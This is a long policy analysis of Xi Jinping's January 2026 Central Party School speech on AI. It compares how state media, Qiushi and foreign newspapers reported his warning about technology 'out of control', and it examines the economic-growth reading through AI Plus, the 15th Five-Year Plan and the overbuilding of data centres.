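# Xi Jinping's January 2026 speech on artificial intelligence: what he said, what he meant by control, and what followed

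## How Chinese leaders give instructions about AI

On 20 January 2026 Xi Jinping, who heads the Chinese Communist Party and the state, opened a study session for provincial and ministerial officials at the Central Party School in Beijing with a speech on the country's next five-year plan. State media later published a passage in which he ranked artificial intelligence with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and warned that it could slip out of control. The New York Times reported the remarks on 2 February as a sign that China wants to move fast on AI while making its companies obey the rules.

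People can reasonably disagree about what Xi meant by "control." He may have been adding a routine caution to a policy of growth, referring to the Party's hold over what people in China read and say, or worrying about AI systems that nobody can direct or stop. It is hard to choose between these readings without knowing how Chinese leaders talk to their officials, because most of the phrases in a speech like this were already in use before it.

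### The class at the Party School

The Central Party School trains the Party's upper and middle ranks. Its sessions for provincial and ministerial officials began with a 1999 seminar on finance, according to Beijing Review's *Ministerial officials crucial to state governance* (2017), and the Party has held one almost every year since. Xinhua, the state news agency, ranks them above all the school's other classes, according to *Xinhua Explains "Critical Minority"* (2021), a digest by the Indian research centre CCAS.

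The attendance list supports this. The official report of the January 2026 opening, Xinhua's *习近平在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班开班式上发表重要讲话* (2026), lists the heads of the provinces, central Party and government departments, state-owned banks, companies and universities, and the armed forces. All seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leaders, also attended. Xi was therefore speaking to the people who would regulate, fund and buy AI. The private companies that build many of China's best-known AI models are not on the list.

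According to the consultancy Trivium China's note *Xi wants top officials focused on manufacturing* (2026), Xi uses the yearly speech to explain the latest plenum and the main issues of the year ahead. A plenum is a full meeting of the Central Committee, the few hundred senior members who formally run the Party between its five-yearly congresses. The Fourth Plenum, in October 2025, adopted recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers the economy and society from 2026 to 2030. The government turns such recommendations into a full plan and puts it to the legislature in March, while provinces and ministries write their own plans to match. This drafting was still under way in January. In the edited text of the speech, *在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班上的讲话* (2026), Xi complained of localities that blindly follow fashions or simply outsource the planning.

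He also explains the thinking behind a policy. In *这个研讨班上,习近平一系列讲话为何如此重要?*, a Xinhua article on why these speeches matter, Wang (2021) recalled that Xi taught "supply-side reform" in 2016 with the story of Chinese shoppers going abroad for rice cookers and toilet seats. The officials then pass the explanation on to their subordinates. Cai Songtao, Party secretary of Lankao county in Henan province, admitted in Beijing Review that he sometimes missed the essence of central instructions, and said that provincial officials passed them on more accurately after a session.

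In a Politburo study session, by contrast, the people being taught are the Party's top leaders, the two dozen or so members of the Politburo. Cao (2020), in *CPC tradition of learning emphasized*, dated the regular sessions to 2002 and counted 65 of them in Xi's first eight years. According to the translator's notes to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), each session covers one policy subject, with a lecture by an outside expert, a discussion among the members and a speech by Xi. Lower officials study the published summary for signals.

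That difference affects how much we can infer from a sentence about AI. When the Politburo spends an afternoon on AI, the whole summary is about AI. Xi's January 2026 speech at the Party School also covered manufacturing, consumer demand, the shrinking population and corruption. (Ten days later the Politburo held a session on "future industries", which the Washington think tank CSIS translated in *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026).) A remark at the Party School therefore provides little detail about AI policy, but it is better evidence of which ideas about AI Xi wanted every governor and minister to remember.

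### What reaches print, and when

The public first learns of a speech like this from a readout, an official summary that Xinhua issues the same day. State media do not publish a transcript. The readout is mostly paraphrase, in paragraphs that begin "Xi pointed out" or "Xi stressed". State television carried the January 2026 readout on its evening news, available in English as CCTV's *Xi Jinping Delivered an Important Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2026), and the People's Daily (2026) printed it the next morning. It does not mention AI by name, and the closest phrase is a reference to a new round of technological revolution.

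Longer features follow the readout. In January 2026 they came out on the 24th, the day after the session closed, and mixed direct quotations that the readout lacked with the reporters' own sentences. A warning outside quotation marks is the news agency's wording, and may or may not be Xi's.

*Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, comes last. It prints edited texts of Xi's speeches under his name, and published the January 2026 speech on 30 April, 100 days after he gave it. The delay is not unusual. Xi addressed the same annual session on 11 January 2021, and *Qiushi* published that text on 30 April that year, according to a study pack by 人文学院 (2021), the humanities school of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Other speeches take far longer to appear. A columnist in SCMP, the Hong Kong newspaper, has noted that the original texts of leaders' internal speeches may stay secret for years.

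The editors who translated a *Qiushi* article by Chen, the minister of state security, call the journal a highly authoritative source on the Party's official position. They are right, but the journal gives that position as of the day of printing. For example, in a passage unrelated to AI, the January features quoted Xi telling officials not to throw away the strengths of old industries, and adding that by "old" he did not mean backward, since backward industries should go. The *Qiushi* version keeps the instruction but omits the explanation. So a phrase's absence from the readout is weak evidence that Xi never said it, and a phrase missing from *Qiushi* may simply have been cut in the spring.

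### How a phrase becomes a rule

Party officials treat wording itself as an instruction. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, reports that leaders argue over a set phrase, or *tifa*, in internal channels before announcing it, and that officials then show loyalty by repeating it word for word. A changed word in a speech is therefore worth noticing.

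The set phrase used most often about AI is "development and security", the Party's formula for pursuing growth while guarding against threats to the state and society. Officials must "coordinate" the two, and Xi told the January 2026 session that security is the precondition for development. The formula is not specific to AI, and Cao reported Xi using it about the armed forces in July 2020. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "security" and "safety", so a sentence about AI *anquan* can concern a subversive answer from a chatbot, a stolen database or a machine that ignores its operators. Only the context shows which is meant.

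Officials study a speech after it is given. 党委宣传部理宣办's *二级中心组理论学习专项辅导材料* (2019), a study pack from the propaganda department at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, covers Xi's address to the 2019 session on guarding against major risks. It opens with questions for the university's officials, including where the major risks lie and what leading officials should do when they meet one.

Then the government issues documents, some much more binding than others. In 1979 the State Council, China's cabinet, neither approved nor banned collective enterprises in the countryside, and told localities to explore according to local conditions. In 2011 it capped national water use at 670 billion cubic metres a year and divided the total into quotas. At least up to 2017, new industries more often received loose directives. A broad statement from Xi about AI can lead to either kind, so the speech alone gives little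 indication of how binding the resulting documents will be.

For AI, two bodies supply much of the detail that such statements leave out. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, writes and enforces most of China's rules for AI services. Before offering a service to the public, a company must register it with the CAC and include test results. TC260 is the national committee that writes China's technical standards for cybersecurity and AI security, which set out what companies should test for and how.

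### What Xi had already said about AI

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018. The readout, translated in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018), is mostly about catching up and getting ahead. Xi wanted core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" and urged scientists into the "no man's land" at the frontier of research. He told officials to exploit China's vast quantities of data and its huge market, and listed many uses for AI, from medicine and elder care to smart cities and public security. A couple of sentences near the end dealt with risk. He told officials to analyse and prevent potential dangers, protect the people's interests and national security, and make sure AI was "secure, reliable, and controllable". He also asked for research on the legal and ethical questions.

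Five years later, on 18 October 2023, Xi announced a set of AI principles for other governments at a Beijing summit for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published them as the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The initiative presents self-reliance as a grievance, saying that China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, which in 2023 fairly plainly meant American controls on chips. The uses of AI it mentions are diplomatic ones, such as work on climate change and biodiversity.

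The initiative is more specific about risk than the 2018 readout. The Chinese government called for testing based on levels of risk and for joint work against terrorists' misuse of AI, and asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Of Xi's main statements before 2026, this is probably the closest to a fear of machines escaping their makers. In the same text, the government also opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". The text can therefore be quoted to support the view that Beijing's real worry is runaway machines or the view that it is political stability.

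Lower-level bodies also took up the initiative quickly. The CAC released it, according to Digital Watch's *China launches global AI governance initiative*. In early November, at a TC260 conference, CAC bureau director Gao Lin proposed using it as the guiding framework for new standards, according to SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standard-setting. In 2024, less than a year after Xi's keynote, TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, a list of risks and remedies it had drawn up to implement the initiative.

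The Politburo returned to AI on 25 April 2025, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek's models impressed the industry. Despite that success, Xi was still concerned about relying on foreign technology. He acknowledged weak points in basic theory and core technologies, in a sentence that CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) gives in Chinese and English. He called for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software. He wanted companies to lead on applications, with AI upgrading traditional industries and opening new ones, and offered them support through government procurement, tax policy and more AI teaching at every stage of education.

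This time risk got its own paragraph. Xi said that AI brought both "unprecedented" opportunities and unprecedented risks and challenges. He asked for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Specialists in an online forum, Webster and Loke's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, disagreed about how significant this was. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took it as Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, of the AI safety group Concordia AI, noted that the leadership had never before called AI risks unprecedented. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed since 2018. She found no mention of language models, agents or artificial general intelligence, and the invited lecturer came from an older school of machine learning.

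Toner's argument is stronger on substance. The adjective and the call for an emergency system were new, but Xi named no concrete way in which AI might do harm. Wagner and Zhou pointed this out themselves and concluded that the speech gave more emphasis to existing priorities without changing their direction.

The April 2025 readout also uses *kekong* ("controllable") in two contexts that English readers could confuse. Xi asked for chips and software that are *zizhu kekong*, usually translated as "autonomously controllable". Graham Webster, who edited the forum, explains that *zizhu* there means free of problematic foreign dependence. A few paragraphs later Xi asked for AI that is safe, reliable and *kekong*. He didn't specify the danger in that passage, whereas the danger in the passage on chips is a foreign supplier.

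Officials at the Party School on 20 January 2026 had therefore heard much of this before. The idea that AI was leading a new technological revolution was more than seven years old, as were the demand for home-grown core technology, the push to use AI across the economy, and the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable". Human control had featured in China's diplomatic statements since 2023, and "unprecedented" risk in the Politburo's since spring 2025. If Xi repeated any of these, he was confirming existing policy. The word *shikong*, the usual Chinese term for a system or situation getting out of control, does not appear in any of the three earlier texts. They also contain no deadline, no responsible agency and no ban on developers building a particular ability.

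## What Xi said in January 2026 and how it became public

The readout of Xi's speech, the Xinhua feature of 24 January and the text in *Qiushi* differ a good deal on AI. The foreign newspaper reports, which drew largely on Xinhua's material, differ too. The warning that technology could get out of control (*shikong*) appears in the feature and in some of the English reports that drew on it, but not in the readout or *Qiushi*.

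### The readout of 20 January

Xinhua's readout covers the speech in eight paragraphs, two of which mention technology. Xi begins by praising five-year plans as a strength of China's political system and telling officials how to study the plenum's decisions. Towards the end, he discusses the drafting of local plans, the conduct of officials and corruption.

Technology first comes up in the third paragraph, on how to judge the situation at home and abroad. Xi told officials to weigh every factor but to watch for changes in a few key ones. His two examples were world affairs and a "new round" of revolution in science and technology and of change in industry. The translation comes from *Xi Addresses Key Provincial & Ministerial Officials on 15th FYP* (2026) in Tracking People's Daily, a newsletter on the Party's main newspaper. Xi did not say what the changes were, or whether officials should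 welcome or fear them.

The fourth paragraph is about industry. Xi wanted every region and industry to become greener, more integrated and more *zhinenghua*, which means building computing and automation, including AI, into production. The word appears as "intelligentization" in Tracking People's Daily, "intelligence" in the English version of CCTV's report, and "intelligent" in Cao's (2026) China Daily article, *Good start for new five-year plan stressed*. Xi also asked for "new quality productive forces", his name for growth that comes from advanced technology, and told officials to develop them in ways that suit local conditions.

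The readout has one sentence on security, in the paragraph on living standards and local government. It is an instruction for officials to coordinate development and security, prevent risks of all kinds, and protect national security and social stability, and nothing connects it to technology. Premier Li Qiang, who chaired the meeting and added his own remarks, did not mention technology either. Nothing in the readout indicates that Xi discussed AI.

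### Xinhua's feature of 24 January

The AI remarks came out four days after the speech, in a feature by the Xinhua reporters Yang Weihan and Zhang Yan. Qingdao Daily Press (2026) and Zhejiang Daily (2026) both printed it on 25 January, and the AI passage has the same wording and punctuation in each. The headline was about officials' duty to produce achievements that stand the test of practice and history. (Xinhua put out a second feature that day, on how people around the country had received the speech. The heads of a medical scanner company and a laser company both talked about technology in it, and neither mentioned AI.)

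Yang and Zhang gave AI two short paragraphs. The first is a direct quotation from Xi, who said that frontier technologies such as AI, quantum technology and biotechnology were emerging together in the current technological revolution, and that AI was attracting the most attention. He added that AI "is regarded as" another epoch-making major technological transformation, after the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Most retellings omit the phrase "is regarded as" (*bei renwei shi*). Xi was repeating a common view of AI, one he was clearly willing to endorse in front of every governor and minister in the country.

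The quotation ends there, and the second paragraph is in the reporters' words. Yang and Zhang wrote that misapplying AI and other frontier technologies will cause security problems such as false information and data theft, and may even bring a risk of *jishu shikong*, technology out of control. An instruction follows, also without quotation marks, for officials to act early and while problems are small, to anticipate and prevent, and to proceed with care.

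The reporters put both paragraphs under a question about how to balance development and security, one of several pairs of goals that they said people at the session kept returning to. Other pairs were old and new industries, and domestic and foreign markets. It is unclear where the warning came from, because the feature covers all four days of the session. After Xi's speech, the officials held group discussions and studied on their own, and Yang and Zhang quoted several of them without naming them. The warning could be a paraphrase of Xi, a summary of what the officials told each other, or a transition that the reporters wrote themselves.

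Shortly after that, they quoted Xi again, apparently from the same speech. He recalled that security had been his main subject at the first of these sessions after the 2012 Party congress, where he took power. So he was thinking about security that morning, though the quotation does not connect it to AI.

### How the remarks reached readers of English

On 26 January, Trivium China (2026) told clients that a Xinhua feature had disclosed a discussion of AI's development and security risks, which had "featured prominently" at the session. "Prominently" is a strong word for a subject that the readout left out, although the reporters wrote that the balance between development and security came up often.

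The South China Morning Post concentrated on the economic side of the speech, at least as summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). In this summary, which doesn't mention control, Xi calls AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compares it with the industrial revolution and the early internet. He also warns against waste, telling provincial governments not to rush into new industries all at once or drop old ones in their enthusiasm.

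The summary is a little unreliable in other respects. Tom's Hardware reported that Xi called AI "comparable to" quantum computing and biotechnology, but in the Chinese he listed the three together and then singled out AI. It also reported that he wanted faster progress on home-grown technology and a "whole-of-nation" effort to break bottlenecks. Neither point is in the readout or in *Qiushi*, so they may have come from an earlier speech or from documents about the plan.

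The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* appeared on 2 February, 13 days after the speech, and made the remarks widely known. Newspapers elsewhere reprinted it, including Malaysia's The Star (*Move fast, but obey the rules*, 2026). In the first two paragraphs, which cover the speech, Xi tells officials that China is on the cusp of an "epoch-making major technological revolution", ranks AI with the three older inventions, and warns that China must not let it "spiral out of control". The Times attributed the warning to Xi "according to state media".

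The rest of the article is about regulation. The Times presented the remarks as a sign of a tension in policy, because China's leaders have decided that AI will drive growth over the next decade but cannot let it disturb social stability or the Party's hold on society. The evidence for this tension is substantial, but it concerns the rules, not Xi's speech. For example, Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, warned investors before its Hong Kong share listing about the burden of complying with half a dozen or more sets of AI rules. The Times quoted two academics, a think-tank researcher and a lawyer, none of whom commented on the speech. Xi was talking to officials, and the passage that the article draws on does not mention companies or tell them to obey anything.

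On the same day, 2 February, the safety group Concordia AI sent out a new issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Its top item covered the same Xinhua sentence, but where the Times attributed the warning to Xi, Concordia wrote that "state media" had referred to AI "loss of control" after a study session of the top leadership. Concordia's attribution is more accurate, because the quotation marks in the Chinese article close before the warning begins.

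The Times also dated the speech to "late January" and described the meeting as a study session for Party leaders. This could cause confusion because Xi addressed two study sessions that month. He spoke at the opening of the Party School session, which ran from 20 to 23 January. On 30 January he chaired a Politburo study session on new industries, which Xinhua reported the next day in *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026). That was two days before the Times article came out.

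At least one specialist seems to have confused the two meetings. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the World AI Conference of July 2026, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, wrote that Xi had already warned about loss of control at a Politburo session in January, while discussing future technologies in general. If she meant the sentence in Xinhua's feature, the meeting was the one at the Party School. She was right that Xi was discussing more than AI, since the reporters wrote of "AI and other frontier technologies."

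### The text in *Qiushi*

The version of the speech that *Qiushi* published on 30 April discusses AI in only one sentence. It appears in the part about judging the situation, where the readout mentions technological revolution. Xi says that this revolution, "represented by" AI, is breaking through at an accelerating pace and giving rise to new ways of producing, living, learning and working. He says it has helped development in many respects but also brings "some latent dangers", and so places new and higher demands on officials, who must use the opportunities to pursue development and strengthen governance to avoid the risks.

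Xi does not say what the dangers are. He does not mention false information, data theft or loss of control, and he does not use the word "epoch-making" or refer to the steam engine. In the next sentence he moves on to his second example of a changing situation, China's shrinking and ageing population. He discusses security much later in the text but does not mention AI there.

The different placement changes the reader's impression. Yang and Zhang used AI as their main example of the conflict between development and security, whereas in *Qiushi* it appears as a fact that planners have to take into account, like the falling number of births.

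### The versions side by side

The table compares the accounts on how large a change Xi expected, what he compared it with, what he warned of, and what he told officials to do about it.

| Version | Scale of the change | Historical comparison | Warning | Instruction to officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout, 20 January | A "new round" of technological revolution; no mention of AI | None | Risks in general | Watch for changes in key factors |
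| Xinhua feature, 24 January | "Epoch-making major" transformation (quoting Xi) | Steam engine, electricity, internet (quoting Xi) | False information, data theft, even technology out of control (reporters' words) | Act early and while problems are small, anticipate and prevent, take care (reporters' words) |
| South China Morning Post, as summarised by Tom's Hardware | "Epoch-making" transformation | Industrial revolution, early internet | Reckless investment in new industries | Keep old industries; adapt to local conditions |
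| The New York Times, 2 February | "Epoch-making major" revolution | Steam engine, electricity, internet | AI must not "spiral out of control" (credited to Xi) | Act early and decisively, anticipate and prevent, take care |
| *Qiushi*, 30 April | New ways of producing, living, learning and working | None | "Some latent dangers" | Use the opportunities; strengthen governance to avoid risks |

Some differences between the English accounts come only from translation. The Times translated *biange* as "revolution" and the South China Morning Post translated it as "transformation", which is closer. Chinese leaders use a stock phrase that pairs a technological *geming* with an industrial *biange*, and translators of the readout turned the first into "revolution" and the second into "transformation". Xi used both words in his sentence about AI, describing it as the most striking transformation within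 a current technological revolution. The Times' wording makes AI the whole revolution, which is a slightly bigger claim than he made. The Times also added "on the cusp".

The translation of *shikong* makes more difference, because each English version suggests a different danger. The word combines "lose" and "control", and the Chinese sentence does not specify who loses control or how. "Spiral out of control" suggests a situation that gets steadily worse, such as a price war or a riot. "Run out of control", an equally natural translation, sounds more like a machine that its operator can no longer control. Concordia chose "loss of control", a technical term among AI safety researchers for systems that people can no longer direct or stop.

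*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, published the paper on 20 January, the day Xi spoke. The researchers noted that people generally treat loss of control as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on how one defines control.

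The Times also shortened the warning in a way that changes its meaning. In the Xinhua sentence, if somebody misapplies the technology, the results could include false information, data theft and, last, "even" loss of control. The Times kept only loss of control and turned a statement about what could happen into a command that China must not allow it. The word "decisively" is also not in the Chinese instruction, which is about catching problems while they are small.

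### Whether Xi gave the warning

Without a transcript, nobody outside the system can check the feature or *Qiushi* against what Xi said in the hall, but comparing the two with each other is fairly informative.

The feature's direct quotations look reliable. At least eight of them reappear in *Qiushi* almost word for word, including remarks on industrial policy, domestic demand and officials who panic when a situation gets complicated. We can therefore be confident that Xi ranked AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, even though *Qiushi* left that remark out.

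The warning about control could be in Xi's own words even though it has no quotation marks, because Yang and Zhang used other sentences of his without marking them. They wrote, in their own voice, that how officials think about achievement is a fundamental question for the Party, and that technological innovation is racing ahead and new things keep appearing. Both sentences appear word for word in *Qiushi* under Xi's name.

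But much of the text outside quotation marks is clearly the reporters' own. They liked proverbs, and just before the second quotation about security they wrote a line about high winds and rough seas that reads like newspaper style. It is also odd that they stopped quoting Xi just before the most newsworthy sentence in the passage, if he had said it in a form they could use.

*Qiushi*'s sentence on AI follows the same order as the two paragraphs in the feature: a great change, then dangers, then a call for officials to manage them. Xi therefore probably did follow his praise of AI with some kind of warning, and the reporters were probably condensing it. The published record doesn't show whether the warning mentioned false information or data theft, or used the word *shikong*.

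I don't think the evidence shows that the difference between January and April reflects a change of policy, with the leadership deciding to play down the danger.

The editors also cut a lot of harmless material. Xi's remark that foreign politicians had praised China's five-year plans to him at diplomatic events was reduced to a few words about wide international praise. His complaint about officials who leave their problems to their successors lost most of its detail. Xi also pointed out that local leadership teams were about to change, a remark that Zhejiang Daily (2026) quoted on 26 February but *Qiushi* omitted. The editors cut the mention of the steam engine too, although Xi used the same three inventions to introduce AI in a speech in Shanghai that July.

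Xi also may not have spoken the *Qiushi* sentence in January exactly as printed, since editors can add and rephrase as well as cut. The readout lists the international situation among the key factors that officials should watch. The matching passage in *Qiushi* gives examples about AI and population but none about international affairs, which suggests that somebody reworked that part of the speech before it was printed.

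The evidence for the three readings of the speech is therefore unequal. Those who think it was mainly about growth can quote Xi directly on the size of the change and on using its opportunities. Those who think it was about control, whether of information or of machines, have to rely on a sentence by Xinhua's reporters, who listed false information first among the dangers.

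## The view that the speech is mainly about economic growth

The simplest of the three readings is that Xi wanted officials to use AI in the economy without wasting money or causing disorder. A leader who tells every province that a technology ranks with electricity has good reason to worry that many of them will build the same thing.

### Manufacturing and "new quality productive forces"

The occasion supports this reading, since Xi was explaining a five-year plan to the officials who had to write local versions of it. In the Xinhua readout's paragraph on industry, he asked them to keep manufacturing at a "reasonable proportion" of the economy and to build up its advanced branches. Trivium China told clients the next day that improving manufacturing was the plan's overarching goal, and predicted more friction with the United States and the European Union as Chinese firms became more competitive.

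Trivium wrote that note three days before Xinhua published the remarks on AI, so it doesn't help interpret them. But the remarks fit the theme easily. The steam engine, electricity and the internet changed economies because factories, offices and households adopted them, often over decades. Someone thinking about growth would naturally compare AI to them.

Xi's clearest warnings that day were also economic. He told officials not to "blindly or recklessly rush in all at once" or "abandon the old in favor of the new", according to Tom's Hardware, which took the quotations from the South China Morning Post. These are direct quotations, unlike the warning about control.

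Xi was talking about how to develop "new quality productive forces". "Productive forces" is a Marxist term for the labour, tools and knowledge with which a society produces things, and the "new quality" kind relies on advanced technology. The nearest idea in mainstream economics is a rise in total factor productivity, which means getting more output from the same labour and capital. China Daily linked the two in 2025, reporting that AI was increasingly raising total factor productivity and that the government wanted AI used more widely to speed up the development of the new forces. An old steel mill that uses AI to run its furnaces can count as a new quality productive force as much as a new robot factory can. Xi could therefore promote the new forces and, in the same speech, tell provinces to keep their old industries.

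### The AI Plus programme

The government already had a programme for this, the "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council published on 26 August 2025, five months before the speech, and addressed to every province and ministry. According to *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), a translation by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, the policy covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and international cooperation.

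The State Council set ambitious adoption targets. It wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The devices include cars, phones, computers, robots and wearables. The State Council did not define the penetration rate, so it is unclear whether a province could meet the target just because most people there had bought a new phone. By 2035, it wants China to have fully entered a stage of "intelligent economy" and "smart society".

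The instructions are broad. Officials are to promote AI in crop breeding, medical diagnosis, teaching, elder care and bidding for public contracts. The State Council promised financial support and government purchasing, and asked for more tolerance of failed applications. It put the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, in charge of coordination.

The last of the policy's 14 numbered measures deals with security. It covers opaque models, false outputs and biased algorithms, and calls for monitoring, early-warning and emergency-response systems. The State Council attached no date, numerical target or responsible agency to that measure. The policy gave officials a rough idea of how much AI Beijing wanted in use by 2027, but no comparable standard for how safe it had to be.

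A companion policy, the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, applies the programme to factories. According to CSET's translation, the government plans to choose 1,000 benchmark companies and wants three to five general-purpose models deeply applied in manufacturing, with specialised models for every industrial sector. These are targets for using models, and a province could help meet them without a leading AI developer of its own.

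### AI in the final plan

The legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, and the government published it the next day. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one, in DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

Most of the policy on AI is in three chapters, available in English in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The first covers computing power, algorithms and data. The second repeats much of AI Plus, and its stated aim is to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". In the third, on regulation, the government promises to manage AI risks over a system's whole life cycle and to crack down on data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

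Elsewhere in the plan, the government promises to keep manufacturing at an appropriate share of the economy, much as Xi asked in January. It also tells officials to avoid investing public money inefficiently or building too far ahead of need. None of the plan's 20 headline indicators measures AI directly. The closest is the share of GDP from core digital industries, which the government wants to raise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030.

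Under the plan, the government will also explore paths to "general AI" and study the feasibility of very large computing clusters. It promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI and other advanced technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The plan fits well with a weaker version of the growth reading, in which wide use comes first, but is hard to reconcile with a strong version, in which Beijing cares only about useful applications and has no interest in the frontier.

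### The sessions of 30 January and 11 February

The "future industries" that the Politburo studied on 30 January include nuclear fusion, quantum computing, biomanufacturing and "embodied AI", which mostly means robots, according to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026). Trivium calculated that the current Politburo had spent about a quarter of its study sessions on technology, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023.

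Xi's instructions, which CSIS translated, closely resemble his economic advice at the Party School. He said regions should develop different industries according to their conditions, and future industries should complement traditional ones. Companies should lead, and the government should support them through tax policy and finance because these industries take a long time to develop and carry high market risks. He also asked for flexible and effective regulation, and told officials to balance development and security. The readout does not mention AI by name or technology getting out of control.

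Premier Li Qiang held a State Council study session on 11 February, this time entirely on AI. He called for large-scale commercial use and better coordination of data, computing power and electricity, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). Li also wanted better laws, application standards and ethical guidelines, but the official summary contains no warning about loss of control. If Xi's main message in January had been that AI was becoming dangerous, we would expect Li to have given the danger more attention three weeks later. The summary is short, though, and Li may have said more at the session.

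The government's annual work report, submitted to the legislature on 5 March, had the same priorities. The government promised to expand AI Plus and encourage large-scale commercial use in key sectors, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

### Duplicated projects and idle data centres

The warning against rushing in came after local governments had rushed to attract data centres. Beijing launched a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" in 2022 to move computing work to western provinces, where land and renewable electricity are cheap. *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, by the Australian defence and security think tank ASPI, describes how local officials offered subsidies, tax benefits and low rents to attract investment and improve their political standing. It also describes how provinces outside the programme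 joined in. Shaanxi, for example, built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one of the programme's hubs.

Many of the western sites lacked fast enough connections, skilled workers or local customers. Developers can train a model far from its users, but answers to users' questions have to arrive quickly, so much of the work stayed in the east. Some western centres used only 20% to 30% of their capacity, compared with a policy goal of more than 60%.

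Across China, developers had announced over 500 data centre projects and finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, and up to 80% of the new capacity was idle, according to Chinese reports that MIT Technology Review collected and TechRadar summarised. The head of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, warned that companies were building capacity without fully thinking through how it would be used, Tom's Hardware reported.

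Xi had complained about this himself at an earlier Party meeting. According to ASPI, he listed AI, computing power and electric vehicles and asked whether every province had to develop these industries. He also criticised officials who invest hastily and leave before the debts appear. These remarks are probably the best evidence that his January warning about rushing in was meant to cover AI as well as other new industries.

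The 80% figure is now out of date as a description of the country. By April 2026, AI developers and cloud companies were short of computing power, and were rationing services and raising prices, according to Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026). At the end of June, the country's computing facilities were running at 71.4% of capacity, even though AI computing power had grown 177% in a year, according to Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026).

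Computing capacity can sit unused during a shortage, because an old chip in a remote province is a poor substitute for a new one near the users. Liang reported in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that advanced computing was scarce while lower-grade capacity was underused. Local governments kept building computing facilities. Chen (2026) reported in *Backlash vs boom* that Dongguan authorities had announced a 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) computing park in the small coastal town of Shatian, and that Jiashan, a little-known county near Shanghai, had opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan data centre.

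Beijing has responded by directing construction, not trying to stop it. According to ASPI, it told localities not to build large new data centres where existing ones run below 50% of capacity. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) describes how it is also connecting data centres through a national network that sends work to places with spare capacity and cheap power. Ma (2026) argued in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* that planners also want data centres to absorb surplus wind and solar power, and expected investment to rise as a result.

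The worry about old industries has also lasted. On 3 November 2026, Xiao Yuanqi, a senior official at China's financial regulator, said that global investment in AI was "overly concentrated" and was crowding out traditional industries by raising borrowing costs, according to AsiaOne's *AI investment is becoming overly concentrated, Chinese official says* (2026). Xiao was talking about the whole world, but his concern is close to the one Xi raised in January.

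### Analysts who emphasise use

Among the analysts here, only Trivium commented directly on the Party School speech. The others wrote about the five-year plan or AI policy in general, so they support the growth reading indirectly.

In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer, a partner at Trivium, focused on waste. She said local governments had raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often with little regard for demand or the capacity of the electricity grid. In her view, the plan's call for "orderly" construction restores central planners' authority over where computing power goes. On the growth reading, "control" would then mean control over investment.

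Johanna Costigan, an independent writer who co-edited the forum, made the clearest case that Beijing puts using AI ahead of racing to build the strongest model. American AI companies talk constantly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Chinese officials have instead told companies to upgrade existing industries and make efficient use of limited computing power. Costigan pointed out that general-purpose AI appears in the five-year plan but not in the annual work report, which suggests that Beijing sees it as a longer-term goal.

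Chorzempa was more cautious about this contrast. He acknowledged that Chinese companies can look like "fast followers" focused on spreading open models, while American ones race towards AGI. But he found striking similarities between the two governments' plans, since both want to speed up the development and use of AI.

The largest American cloud companies outspent the four largest Chinese firms on AI infrastructure by roughly eight to one, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate that Ma cited. The gap could reflect a Chinese choice to put applications first, but it is weaker evidence of that than it first appears. Ma suggested that Chinese companies spend less partly because they also rely on state-backed data centres. Limits on chip imports also restrict their spending.

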